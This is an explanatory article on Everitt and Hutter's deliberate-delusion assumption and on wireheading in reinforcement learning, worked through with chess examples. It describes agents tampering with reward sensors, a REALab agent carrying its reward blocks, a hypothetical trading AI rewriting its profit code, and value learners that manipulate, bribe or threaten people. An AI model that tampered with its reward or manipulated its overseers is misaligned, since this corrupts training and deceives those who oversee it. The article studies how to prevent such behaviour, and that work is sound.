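# The deliberate-delusion assumption in reward learning: when the reward an agent receives is the reward it was given

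## What does the assumption say, and what do its terms mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action, which changes the state of its surroundings, and receives a number called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to find out which ones bring high reward, and it then favours those. The reward may come from a person who watches the agent or from another program that evaluates it (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*).

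The deliberate-delusion assumption says, loosely, that the reward an agent receives is the reward someone gave it, unless the agent has deliberately arranged otherwise. Everitt and Hutter (2016) made this assumption explicit in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on how to stop agents from interfering with their own reward. Most work in the field leaves it unstated.

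### The path of one reward

Everitt and Hutter's running example is an agent that plays chess. It gets a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 in any other position. To choose a move, the agent needs to estimate both B(s | a), its probability that action a produces state s, and B(r | s), its probability of seeing reward r in state s. For an agent of this type, learning means improving those estimates from experience. For simplicity, the 2016 model covers a single action followed by a single reward.

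Suppose the agent makes a bad move and loses the game. The resulting state s describes the world after the move, including the condition of the agent's own sensors and the position on the board. A designer (Everitt and Hutter use the word "principal"; in the chess example it is a judge) looks at s. The designer's true utility function u* assigns every state a number for how good that state is, and the reward given, ř, is the number for s, so ř = u*(s) = −1.

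The delusion function, d_s, turns the reward the judge gives, ř, into the reward the agent receives, r = d_s(ř). The agent never sees ř itself. The function has the subscript s because it is part of the state, so an action that changes the sensor also changes the function. If the sensor works, d_s(−1) = −1. If the agent has reprogrammed the sensor to always report 1, then d_s(−1) = 1, and the agent receives the reward for a win even though it lost the game.

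Here are four delusion functions that occur in the paper, with what each does to the three chess rewards.

| Reward given (ř) | Identity | Constant 1 | Constant 0 | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (loss) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (neither) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (win) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A state is non-delusional when its delusion function is the identity, meaning that it would pass on every possible reward unchanged, not just the one given. In the bottom row, if an agent with the constant-1 delusion wins, it receives a 1, which is what the judge gave. The state is still delusional, because the agent would also have received a 1 for a loss. So checking a single reward against the judge's verdict can't establish that a sensor is sound.

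The function comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), where it acts on everything the agent observes. It starts as the identity, and the agent can submit a new program for it with each action. Everitt and Hutter apply it only to the reward, so nothing in their model distorts the agent's view of the chessboard.

"Delusion" is a slightly misleading name, because the function falsifies a signal and the agent's beliefs may still be entirely accurate. The chess agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 can predict with certainty that it will see a 1, whatever the position. Ring and Orseau compare their reward-seeking agent with a human drug user, but note that the agent loses none of its capacity to reason or to take in information about the world.

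The more common word for this is wireheading. An artificial agent wireheads when it raises the reward it receives by interfering with how that reward is measured or transmitted. The word recalls the rats in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954), which could push a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Olds and Milner's paper the original wireheading paper.

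### Three kinds of agent

Whether an agent has any reason to touch its delusion function depends on what it maximises.

The ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward received. It gives each action the value

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, summed over all states s and rewards r,

and takes the action with the highest value. Say the chess agent expects to win 60% of the time if it plays honestly and to lose otherwise. Honest play is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Say it could instead spend its effort on setting the sensor to a constant 1, and lose the game for certain. That is worth 1. If it knows about both options, it goes for the sensor.

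A utility agent maximises a fixed function u of the state, specified in advance. It values an action at V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s), which does not include r. If u is 1 for won positions and −1 for lost ones, honest play is again worth 0.2, but tampering with the sensor is now worth −1, because the game is lost whatever the sensor reports. Hibbard, who proposed agents of this sort, explains the idea from introspection. He cares about his health and the people close to him, so he is not attracted to a drug that would make him stop caring about them. Everitt and Hutter see the same contrast in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that offers the most pleasant delusions but leaves its user useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

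The designer of a utility agent has to write down its utility function. This is fairly easy for chess, but may be very hard for a goal like making humans happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which the designers of a neural network may be unable to read. A reward signal avoids both difficulties, because the designer only has to give a number that reflects how satisfied they are.

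*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines value learners as agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start, provided that the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter introduced a version called value reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is the reward. For example, a chess agent of this kind may begin without knowing which positions count as won. It holds a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. When it sees a reward of 1 in some position, it discards every candidate that assigns that position a different number and redistributes their probability among the rest.

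The delusion function matters for learning because the discarding step is sound if it uses ř, the judge's actual verdict, but the agent only has r. In the lost game with the sensor stuck at 1, the true utility function assigns −1 to the position, but the agent sees a 1 and so discards the true function. In this model no later reward can restore it, because its probability is now zero.

### The wording

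Everitt and Hutter therefore need to connect r and ř before they can argue that their agent learns what the designer values. They do so in Assumption 15, "Deliberate delusion". They assume that "unless the agent deliberately chooses self-deluding actions", and they give modifying its own sensors as an example, "the resulting state will be non-delusional" and r will equal ř.

Almost all of the assumption's content is in the word "deliberately". In the 2016 model, every state results from something the agent did, so an altered sensor is always the result of the agent's actions. Without "deliberately", the assumption would be close to a tautology, that the agent will not have an altered sensor unless it does something that leads to one. The word makes it a claim about how sensors fail in practice. It rules out cases where the agent spoils the signal by accident and, by implication, cases where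 a passer-by spoils it on the agent's behalf.

None of the paper's numbered definitions covers "deliberately". The paper defines a delusion function and a non-delusional state exactly, and it gives one example about sensors, but it offers no test for telling a deliberate self-deluding action from an inadvertent one. The best guide is a footnote in which Everitt and Hutter write that, given Assumption 15, the agent will self-delude only if it has an incentive to. So "deliberately" seems to mean something like "because the agent has an incentive to", and on that reading one can look for a deliberate delusion by working out what the agent maximises, without settling whether a program can intend anything. The matching footnote in the shorter conference version of *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does not cite the assumption. It instead calls inadvertent self-delusion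 "typically implausible", which is the same idea stated more openly as an empirical claim.

The assumption is also one-directional, in that it doesn't predict whether a capable agent will delude itself. Someone can consistently accept Assumption 15 whether they expect every advanced agent to wirehead at the first opportunity or think none ever will.

### A wrong reward and a broken link

The model contains two equalities that are easy to confuse. The first, called correct judgement here, is ř = u*(s), which means that the reward given matches what the designer values. The second, called the link, is r = ř, which means that the reward received matches the reward given. Assumption 15 is only about the link. Everitt and Hutter build correct judgement into the model by defining the judge as always giving exactly the true utility of the state.

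Real judges can reward the wrong behaviour. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, describe an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could collect a high reward by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the link between judge and agent worked, since the agent received the reward that the game gave for hitting targets. The judgement was wrong, because the designers wanted a boat that won races. This is reward misspecification. The same paper also describes an imagined house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. In that case the judge may be faultless, but the reward it gives never reaches the robot.

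The 2016 model has no way to describe the boat. One could stipulate that u* counts targets, but the designers would deny that they value targets. One could instead put the error into the delusion function, so that a worthless lap reaches the agent as a high reward. But then Assumption 15 would be false from the outset, because the boat agent did not modify any sensor.

The 2017 paper deliberately takes that second route. It uses a single corruption function that maps a state's true reward directly to the observed reward, without the intermediate quantity ř. The lagoon and the shower are both states in which the observed reward is too high. This simplification is reasonable for the paper's question of how well an agent can do when some of its rewards are wrong, because a wrong reward misleads the agent in the same way whatever caused the error. However, one cannot state the deliberate-delusion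 assumption in the paper's notation, because it has no separate symbol for the reward given.

Later work by some of the same researchers makes the same distinction. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list wireheading and misspecified reward functions as separate reasons why an agent's goals may depart from its designer's. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "reward tampering" for cases in which the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. They exclude what they call gaming, where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without altering it, as the boat did.

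Some cases are hard to classify as a failure of the judgement or of the link to the agent. Suppose the judge is a program that watches the chessboard through a camera, and the agent puts a photograph of a won position in front of the lens. The program then gives a 1, which arrives unaltered. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too, but treat it separately from the case where the agent rewrites the reward function. In the 2016 model, the tidiest answer is to take ř as the verdict on the actual state of the board, and to count the camera as part of the channel between that verdict and the agent. The photograph then makes d_s(−1) = 1, just as a rewired sensor would.

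## Why do reinforcement learning practitioners take the link for granted?

Everitt and Hutter briefly defend Assumption 15 as "very natural", pointing out that practitioners already take for granted that the agent receives the reward they provide. In their view, wireheading only becomes a problem once a highly intelligent agent with enough incentive works out how to disconnect the reward it receives from the reward it was given. They later add that self-delusion usually takes deliberate action, and that the chess agent could have put the same effort into chess. An agent with nothing to gain from a false reading is therefore unlikely to seek one.

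The appeal to practice has some merit, because r = ř holds in most systems practitioners build. But it holds mainly because of how those systems are built, regardless of the agent's incentives, and some systems are built differently.

### Where the textbook puts the reward

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divides every problem into an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. Anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors usually count as environment, even though they are part of its body, because the learning program can only send commands and see what happens. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, but the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. It may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a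 person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

By this rule, the reward computation is part of the environment, even if it runs on hardware inside the robot. Sutton and Barto reason that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. If an agent could declare that it had received a reward, it would have no task left to learn.

That "must" is a requirement on whoever sets up the problem. A real robot or computer may or may not meet it, regardless of where the diagram draws the line between agent and environment. The word "arbitrarily" also limits what the requirement rules out. The agent's actions affect the environment, so putting the reward there only prevents the agent from setting it directly. The agent may still be able to change the reward through a series of ordinary actions. For example, a robot that rolls across the laboratory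 and rewires its reward sensor is only acting on its environment, as the diagram allows.

Sutton and Barto accept that the line between agent and environment can go in different places for different purposes. The choice matters even when nobody tampers with anything. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one can often treat a pre-processing step as part of either the agent or the environment, and that even the optimal value function depends on the choice. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements several theoretical agents in software, calls the standard model "implicitly dualistic" because it treats the agent as separate from the environment, though any real agent is embedded in it.

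The usual notation makes the problem hard to see. Textbook problems are Markov decision processes, which have a single reward function and so a single symbol for reward. Suppose the robot has rewired its sensor to read 1 permanently. In this notation, the robot has reached a state with a reward of 1, and the notation cannot record that the reward should have been 0. A practitioner who works this way never has to assert that r = ř, because the notation has only one symbol for both.

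*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the unstated premise the "secure feedback assumption". It also observes that researchers judge the agent's performance by the same reward signal the agent learns from. This is harmless while the agent can't influence the signal. Once it can, researchers need a separate measure of performance that the agent can't affect.

### Why the link holds in a simulator

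When a program trains an agent to play chess, the agent outputs a move, and the program checks that the move is legal, updates the board, tests whether the game is over, and returns the reward. The agent can only choose legal moves, and no legal move edits the test for checkmate. This is true whether the agent plays at random or better than any human, because it depends on what the actions do, not on how the agent chooses them.

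In the terms of the 2016 model, the delusion function is the identity in every state the agent can reach. The word "deliberately" is then unnecessary, because even an agent that wanted a false reading would have no way to get one. This guarantee is stronger than Assumption 15, and practitioners get it automatically with the simulator.

A simulated agent can wirehead if a programmer gives it the means. Aslanides built a grid world in which an agent looks for a tile that dispenses reward. For one demonstration, he added a "self-modification" tile that makes everything the agent perceives afterwards maximally rewarding. The agent planned six steps ahead, and it explored normally until the new tile was within that range. Then it stopped looking for the dispenser and went straight to the self-modification tile.

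Random hardware faults aside, the simulator argument needs four conditions:

1. The code that computes the reward stays fixed during training. If it updates itself on data that the agent generates, the agent has an indirect way to change it.
2. No action writes to that code, or to anything the code reads apart from the state of the task. What counts is everything the actions can in fact do, including through bugs, which may be more than the designer had in mind.
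3. The number passes from the reward code to the learning algorithm through a private channel that the agent's actions can't reach.
4. No third party, such as an intruder or another program, alters the code or the number on its way.

Everitt and Hutter don't list these conditions, but the practitioners' habit is justified only if something like them holds. Kumar and colleagues suggest treating this kind of isolation as a matter of computer security. Robotics laboratories often achieve it physically, by keeping the robot's working area away from the machines that calculate rewards and run the learning algorithm. Training only on data collected beforehand is safer still, because the agent takes no actions while it learns. But Kumar and colleagues expect realistic deployments to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would again give the agent an opportunity to influence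 its training.

Isolating the reward channel from the agent protects only the link between the reward given and the reward received. The boat-racing agent received exactly the reward that the game gave, and it still learned to circle in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

### Noise is the easier case

Practitioners already expect some error in rewards. Everitt and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward channel. A robot's sensors, for instance, may give different readings as the temperature or the lighting changes. But random noise is a much milder fault than an error that is the same every time, so allowing for noise doesn't mean the field has dealt with faulty sensors.

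Suppose one action has a true average reward of 0.9 and another has a true reward of 0. If the sensor adds or subtracts 0.5 at random, with equal odds, a single reading of each action can mislead the agent, but the errors cancel over time. After 100 tries of each action, the noise will usually shift each average by less than 0.1, which is far too little to change their order. Now suppose instead that the sensor is accurate after the first action but always reads 1 after the second. The averages are 0.9 and 1 after 100 tries, and they are the same after a million. The agent prefers the worthless action and becomes more certain of that preference with experience.

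Noise doesn't even need to average out to zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors by the automatic graders that researchers use to train language models. For a grader that gives 1 or 0, let ρ⁺ be the probability that it rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. If these probabilities depend only on whether the answer is right, then

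expected reward = ρ⁺ + J · r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As long as J is positive, the better action keeps the higher average. The table applies this to the same two actions, treating the first as one that succeeds 90% of the time and the second as one that never succeeds.

| Fault | Average reading, first action | Average reading, second action | Agent prefers |
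|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | First |
| Plus or minus 0.5 at random | 0.9 | 0 | First |
| Random flips, ρ⁺ = 0.2, ρ⁻ = 0.3 (J = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.2 | First |
| Random flips, ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = 0.6 (J = −0.2) | 0.42 | 0.6 | Second |
| Always 1 after the second action | 0.9 | 1 | Second |

So random errors can reverse the order too, but only when they are so frequent that the signal is worse than useless.

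An agent that knows the error rates can even undo the bias. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each reading with a corrected value. With the rates in the third row of the table, the agent would treat a reading of 1 as 1.6 and a reading of 0 as −0.4. A right answer is then worth 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, which are the true rewards. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to the best behaviour with the corrected values. The correction requires more data, because their bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J², making it about four times higher in this example. When they tested the correction with another common algorithm on five Atari games, average scores improved by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

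None of this helps the agent with the stuck sensor, whose errors depend on what the agent did and not only on the true reward. Wang and colleagues mostly assume that error rates are the same in every state. They explain that their guarantee is compatible with the 2017 paper's impossibility result because that result allows any corruption, while they assume a particular random process behind the errors. When the rates are unknown, their method estimates them from repeated readings of the same action in the same state. But a sensor that always reads 1 gives the same reading every time, so repetition would reveal no error. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends this work to perturbations that change which behaviour is best, but its model still makes the probability of each error depend on the size of the true reward.

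A sensor's overall error rate is a poor guide to this kind of fault. If the agent at first takes the second action once every hundred steps, the sensor is wrong only 1% of the time, and an engineer who audited it would probably be satisfied. But as the agent learns from the readings, it takes the second action more and more often, until nearly every reading is wrong.

Experiments with language models show a similar contrast. Their graders misjudge answers, so the fault is in the reward given and not in the link, but the same calculation applies. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly change the speed of learning while J is above zero. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues instead used a grader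 that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean grader. When they gave a false reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

Random noise can do more harm, though. When Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, it collapsed. J was 0.4, so according to the theory, learning should at worst have slowed.

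### When the reward sits within the agent's reach

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to study what happens without isolation. Two blocks in the world replace the reward channel, and the distance between them encodes the agent's current reward. The agent can push the blocks or pick them up like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading as well.

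Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained an ordinary reward-maximising agent in this world. Its task was to collect apples, worth 1 or 10 each. The agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks, which it carried around because moving them produced far larger numbers than any apple. The set-up would have been completely standard reinforcement learning if the reward had been stored out of the agent's reach.

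Any designer who measures reward with a physical sensor is in a milder version of the same position. The sensor is part of the world that the agent acts on, so the second condition holds only to the extent that the agent's actions happen not to affect the sensor. Accidents like the robot in the shower also become possible. Kumar and colleagues argue that the risk of tampering depends heavily on how closely the source of the reward is involved in the task. If a human supervisor gives the reward, an agent that moves boxes has fewer chances to influence that person than one whose job is to talk to them. The size of the agent's actions matters too. If a single action is a high-level command that sets off a long sequence of smaller steps, the agent may be able to tamper with its reward in one action, even when tampering looks remote.

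If the agent can operate the machine that computes its reward, only software permissions protect the reward from tampering. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs most of a trading firm, including writing and executing its programs, and is rewarded for net profit. A program computes the profit figure, and the AI learns to modify that program subtly. The firm could catch this by selling everything it owns, but doing so regularly would be expensive, and in the meantime the firm might believe it has $1 million in assets that would sell for only $10. A language model that runs code on the same machine as its grader is in a similar situation.

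Unlike the chess program, the agent now has an action that falsifies its reward. The link holds only if the agent fails to find that action, can't get permission to take it, or has no reason to take it. A more capable agent is more likely to overcome the first two obstacles, so Everitt and Hutter rely on the third and try to design an agent that gains nothing by deluding itself.

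## How can an agent that learns from reward come to prefer false evidence, and what constraint stops it?

Value reinforcement learning treats reward only as evidence about what the designer values, but this alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with the reward signal. An agent that learns its goal from a signal can gain by making the signal point to an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter show this with a small chess example, then prevent it by limiting which actions the agent may take.

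### Two sets of beliefs

The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B is about what will happen, as in an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. B(s | a) is the agent's belief about the state an action leads to, and B(r | s) is its belief about the reward received in that state. These beliefs can account for a broken sensor.

C is about what the designer values. Before acting, the agent gives each candidate utility function u a prior probability C(u). Each candidate makes an exact prediction about the judge, who will give the reward u(s) in state s if u is the true function. So C(r | s, u) is 1 when u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise. The overall probability of a reward is then

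C(r | s) = Σ C(u) · C(r | s, u), summed over all candidates u,

which is just the combined prior of the candidates that assign r to state s. When a reward arrives, the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s).

This rule sets the probability of any candidate that disagrees with the reward to 0. The agent learns nothing about u from reaching a state alone, because the model sets C(u | s) = C(u). Strictly, the rule should use the judge's verdict ř, but Everitt and Hutter substitute the received reward and justify this later.

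B(r | s) is the agent's probability of receiving reward r in state s, while C(r | s) is its probability that r is the reward given in that state. Suppose a chess agent has no idea which positions count as won and considers all three rewards equally likely to be given. If it reaches a position with its sensor fixed at 1, then C(1 | s) is 1/3 while B(1 | s) is 1. Everitt and Hutter's constraint relies on this difference between B and C.

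The agent values an action at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over all s, r and u.

For each state and reward that might follow action a, the agent works out what it would then believe about the designer's values and scores the state by those later beliefs. V(a) is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each pair of state and reward is.

A good reason to use later beliefs is that an agent may otherwise avoid asking what is right. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is undecided, 50–50, about whether it is right to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask for guidance, which it will follow. If the agent scores outcomes by its present values, causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce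 one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask. If it instead scores each outcome by the values it would hold by then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

### Losing on purpose

An agent that scores outcomes by its later beliefs may, however, gain by choosing what it will later believe. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the chess agent's move leads either to a neutral position or to a lost one. Along with the move, the agent can choose any delusion function it likes. It considers two utility functions possible:

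| Candidate | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The true function is u₁, under which the agent should try to win at chess, as usual. Under u₂, the designer wants the agent to lose. The agent correctly considers u₁ more likely, so it should choose the neutral position.

If the agent does so with an honest sensor, one that passes on every reward unchanged, it receives a reward of 0. Both candidates imply this reward, so the agent's beliefs stay the same. Both also assign the position 0, so the value of this action is 0.

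If it loses with an honest sensor, it expects a −1 with probability 2/3 and a 1 with probability 1/3. After a −1 it would be certain of u₁ and would score the position at −1. After a 1 it would be certain of u₂ and would score the position at 1. So losing honestly is worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

Now suppose it loses with the sensor fixed at 1. The only reward it can receive is 1, and its belief in u₂ becomes

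C(u₂ | lost, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1.

The value of this action is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, the highest available. The agent therefore tampers with its sensor and loses on purpose, even though the true utility of a lost position is −1, because it takes the false reading as proof that the designer wanted it to lose. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading because the agent values the reading only as a way to shift its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

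The agent knows that it will see a 1 whatever the judge decides, so the 1 contains no information about the verdict. The updating rule is at fault because it treats every reward reading as the judge's actual verdict. If the agent also knew how its sensor turned verdicts into readings, it could correct for the change. It would keep its prior of 2/3 and 1/3 after seeing the 1, and losing would be worth −1/3 again.

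Everitt and Hutter consider a design of this kind and think it would probably solve the problem. But the designer would have to specify B(r | s, ř), the probability of each reading given the state and the verdict. They fear this is too difficult in most cases, because it is generally hard to tell from an agent's internal representation whether its sensors have changed. Even allowing for false rewards isn't always enough. Everitt and colleagues later proved that an agent that treats reward only as evidence can still do almost as badly as possible if it can't find out which rewards are false.

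Other ways of learning values have the same weakness. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers what people want by watching what they do, and in apprenticeship learning it can ask a person what it should do. Everitt and Hutter fit both into their model by letting r stand for the person's action or recommendation. C(r | s, u) is then the probability that someone with utility function u would act or advise that way. An agent that can falsify its observations of that person can again steer itself towards an easier goal.

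An agent that learns from people's answers may be able to manipulate its evidence without tampering with its sensors. Armstrong suggests that it could choose which people to ask which questions, ask when they are tired, or phrase a question to get the answer it prefers. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

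### The same value as a reward maximiser

Everitt and Hutter prove, as Lemma 27, that the unconstrained value learner is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser. After reward r in state s, only the candidates with u(s) = r keep any probability. Each of them scores the state at r, and their probabilities add up to 1, so

Σ C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r, summed over u.

Replacing that sum with r turns the value formula into V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, which is the formula for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Learning about utility functions therefore doesn't change what the agent does.

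The proof needs at least one candidate to fit the reward. Otherwise C(r | s) is 0, and Bayes' rule divides by zero. In the chess example, both candidates assign 0 to the neutral position, so neither fits if the agent goes there with its sensor fixed at 1. An ordinary reward maximiser values this option at 1, but Everitt and Hutter value it at 0 because both candidates do.

So the two agents are not quite equivalent in Everitt and Hutter's own example. The value learner is worse because it can only reach a value of 1 by losing, whereas the reward maximiser can get a reward of 1 in either position and so has no particular reason to lose.

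### Beliefs that the agent cannot steer

Everitt and Hutter's remedy builds on a principle from Armstrong's paper. Suppose the cake-or-death agent now scores outcomes by the values it will hold later, and knows that if it asks, the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values will stay evenly split between cake and death, and causing three deaths will be worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up some utility to be told that the answer is cake.

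In both cases the agent knows which way its beliefs about values would move, but it hasn't moved them yet. This can't happen with a Bayesian agent's beliefs about facts. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance of milk in the fridge, they expect that looking will change their estimate to 100% with probability 0.6 and to 0% with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as before. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected evidence.

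He proposes an equivalent rule for values, conservation of expected ethics. For every available action, the agent's current probability for each utility function must equal the average probability it expects to assign to that function later.

The rule still lets the agent learn. Everitt and Hutter explain that deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell anyone whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. A self-deluding action is like deciding to look while putting a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. In the chess example, an agent that loses with an unaltered sensor expects to end up certain of u₁ with probability 2/3 and certain of u₂ with probability 1/3, so its average belief in u₁ is still 2/3 even though it will learn something. If it fixes the sensor at 1 first, it knows in advance that its belief in u₁ will fall from 2/3 to 0, which breaks the rule.

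Armstrong's rule only restricts averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still avoid reliable information. In the same paper, he describes an agent that can make three of an easy option or one of a hard one, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easy one. It will find out before it acts. It expects to make three of the easy option, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But if a reliable source tells it that the right option is the hard one, it will make only one, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Overall, the news makes neither cake nor death more likely to be right, so both averages stay at 0.5 and the rule is satisfied. Armstrong responds with a stronger rule, which requires the averages to stay the same given any fact. Given that cake is easy, the news would lower the probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 0, which breaks the stronger rule. He isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies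 this rule, or whether it is too strict to be useful.

Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016), a blog post, has cruder examples. An agent that learns its values from people's answers could build a robot that rewires people at random to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite. If the agent started out at 50–50, both would satisfy the original rule.

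Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's choices can't change which reward function it learns on average. They use chess to show that an agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Either way, it has an even chance of getting each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap it earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap.

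Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, "uninfluenceable", which holds when the reward function depends only on the environment. The agent can then learn its reward function but can't affect it. They illustrate the difference with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. If the parents are known to agree, the child learns an answer that was already settled, whichever parent they ask. But if the mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor, the child can determine the answer by choosing whom to ask.

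Everitt and Hutter's version is more demanding than an average over everything that might happen. They require

C(u) = Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r), summed over r,

for every candidate u and separately for every state s that the action may lead to. An agent can't satisfy this by offsetting a biased reading in one state against the opposite bias in another.

### The constraint

The constraint they place on the agent doesn't mention beliefs after the update at all. An action is consistency-preserving if

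B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r, in every state s with B(s | a) > 0.

An action is consistency-preserving if, in every state that might follow it, the agent expects to receive each reward exactly as often as its beliefs about the utility function imply. The constrained agent uses the same value formula as before, but it may choose only from these actions.

Here is the check for the lost position in the chess example.

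| Reward | Probability implied by beliefs about utility (C) | Probability of receiving it, honest sensor (B) | Probability of receiving it, sensor fixed at 1 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The constraint allows the agent to lose with an honest sensor, because the two sets of probabilities match, but not with the sensor fixed at 1. It also rules out fixing the sensor at 1 in the neutral position, where both candidates predict a 0. The neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth −1/3, so the agent now chooses the neutral position, as the designer would want.

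Comparing B with C only requires a way to query the agent's own probabilities. Forbidding every action that leaves the sensor altered would be harder. The designer would have to either work out from the agent's internal state whether the sensor has been altered, which is hard if that state is the activity of a neural network, or predict which sequences of movements end in tampering, which Everitt and Hutter also consider very hard to get right. However, the comparison gives a weaker guarantee, since some altered sensors also satisfy the condition. Everitt and Hutter also have to assume that at least one action passes the check, because otherwise the agent would have no permitted action.

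### Why the reward drops out of the formula

Everitt and Hutter's main result, Theorem 14, is that the constrained agent's value formula reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over s and u.

To derive it, take one candidate u and one state s that the action may lead to. The probability that the agent expects to give u after seeing its reward, with each sum running over r, is

Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)

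= Σ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s), by Bayes' rule,

= Σ C(u) · C(r | s, u), because B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel,

= C(u), because each candidate predicts exactly one reward in s, so C(r | s, u) adds up to 1.

So every consistency-preserving action also satisfies Everitt and Hutter's version of Armstrong's rule. They state this step separately as Lemma 13. To get the theorem, group the terms of the original value formula so that everything involving r is together:

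V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · [Σ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)] · u(s), with the inner sum over r and the outer sum over s and u.

The part in brackets is the quantity just worked out, so it equals C(u), and the reduced formula follows.

Division by zero, which caused trouble for the unconstrained agent, isn't a problem here. If no candidate fits a reward, C(r | s) is 0. The constraint then requires B(r | s) to be 0 too, so the agent never expects to receive that reward.

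For the losing move with an honest sensor, the reduced formula gives 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, the same as the longer calculation, but r no longer appears. The agent scores each state by its candidate utility functions, weighted by how likely it considered them before acting, so it can't raise an action's score just by arranging a higher reward reading. Everitt and Hutter conclude that it avoids wireheading in the same sense as a utility agent, which maximises a fixed function of the state.

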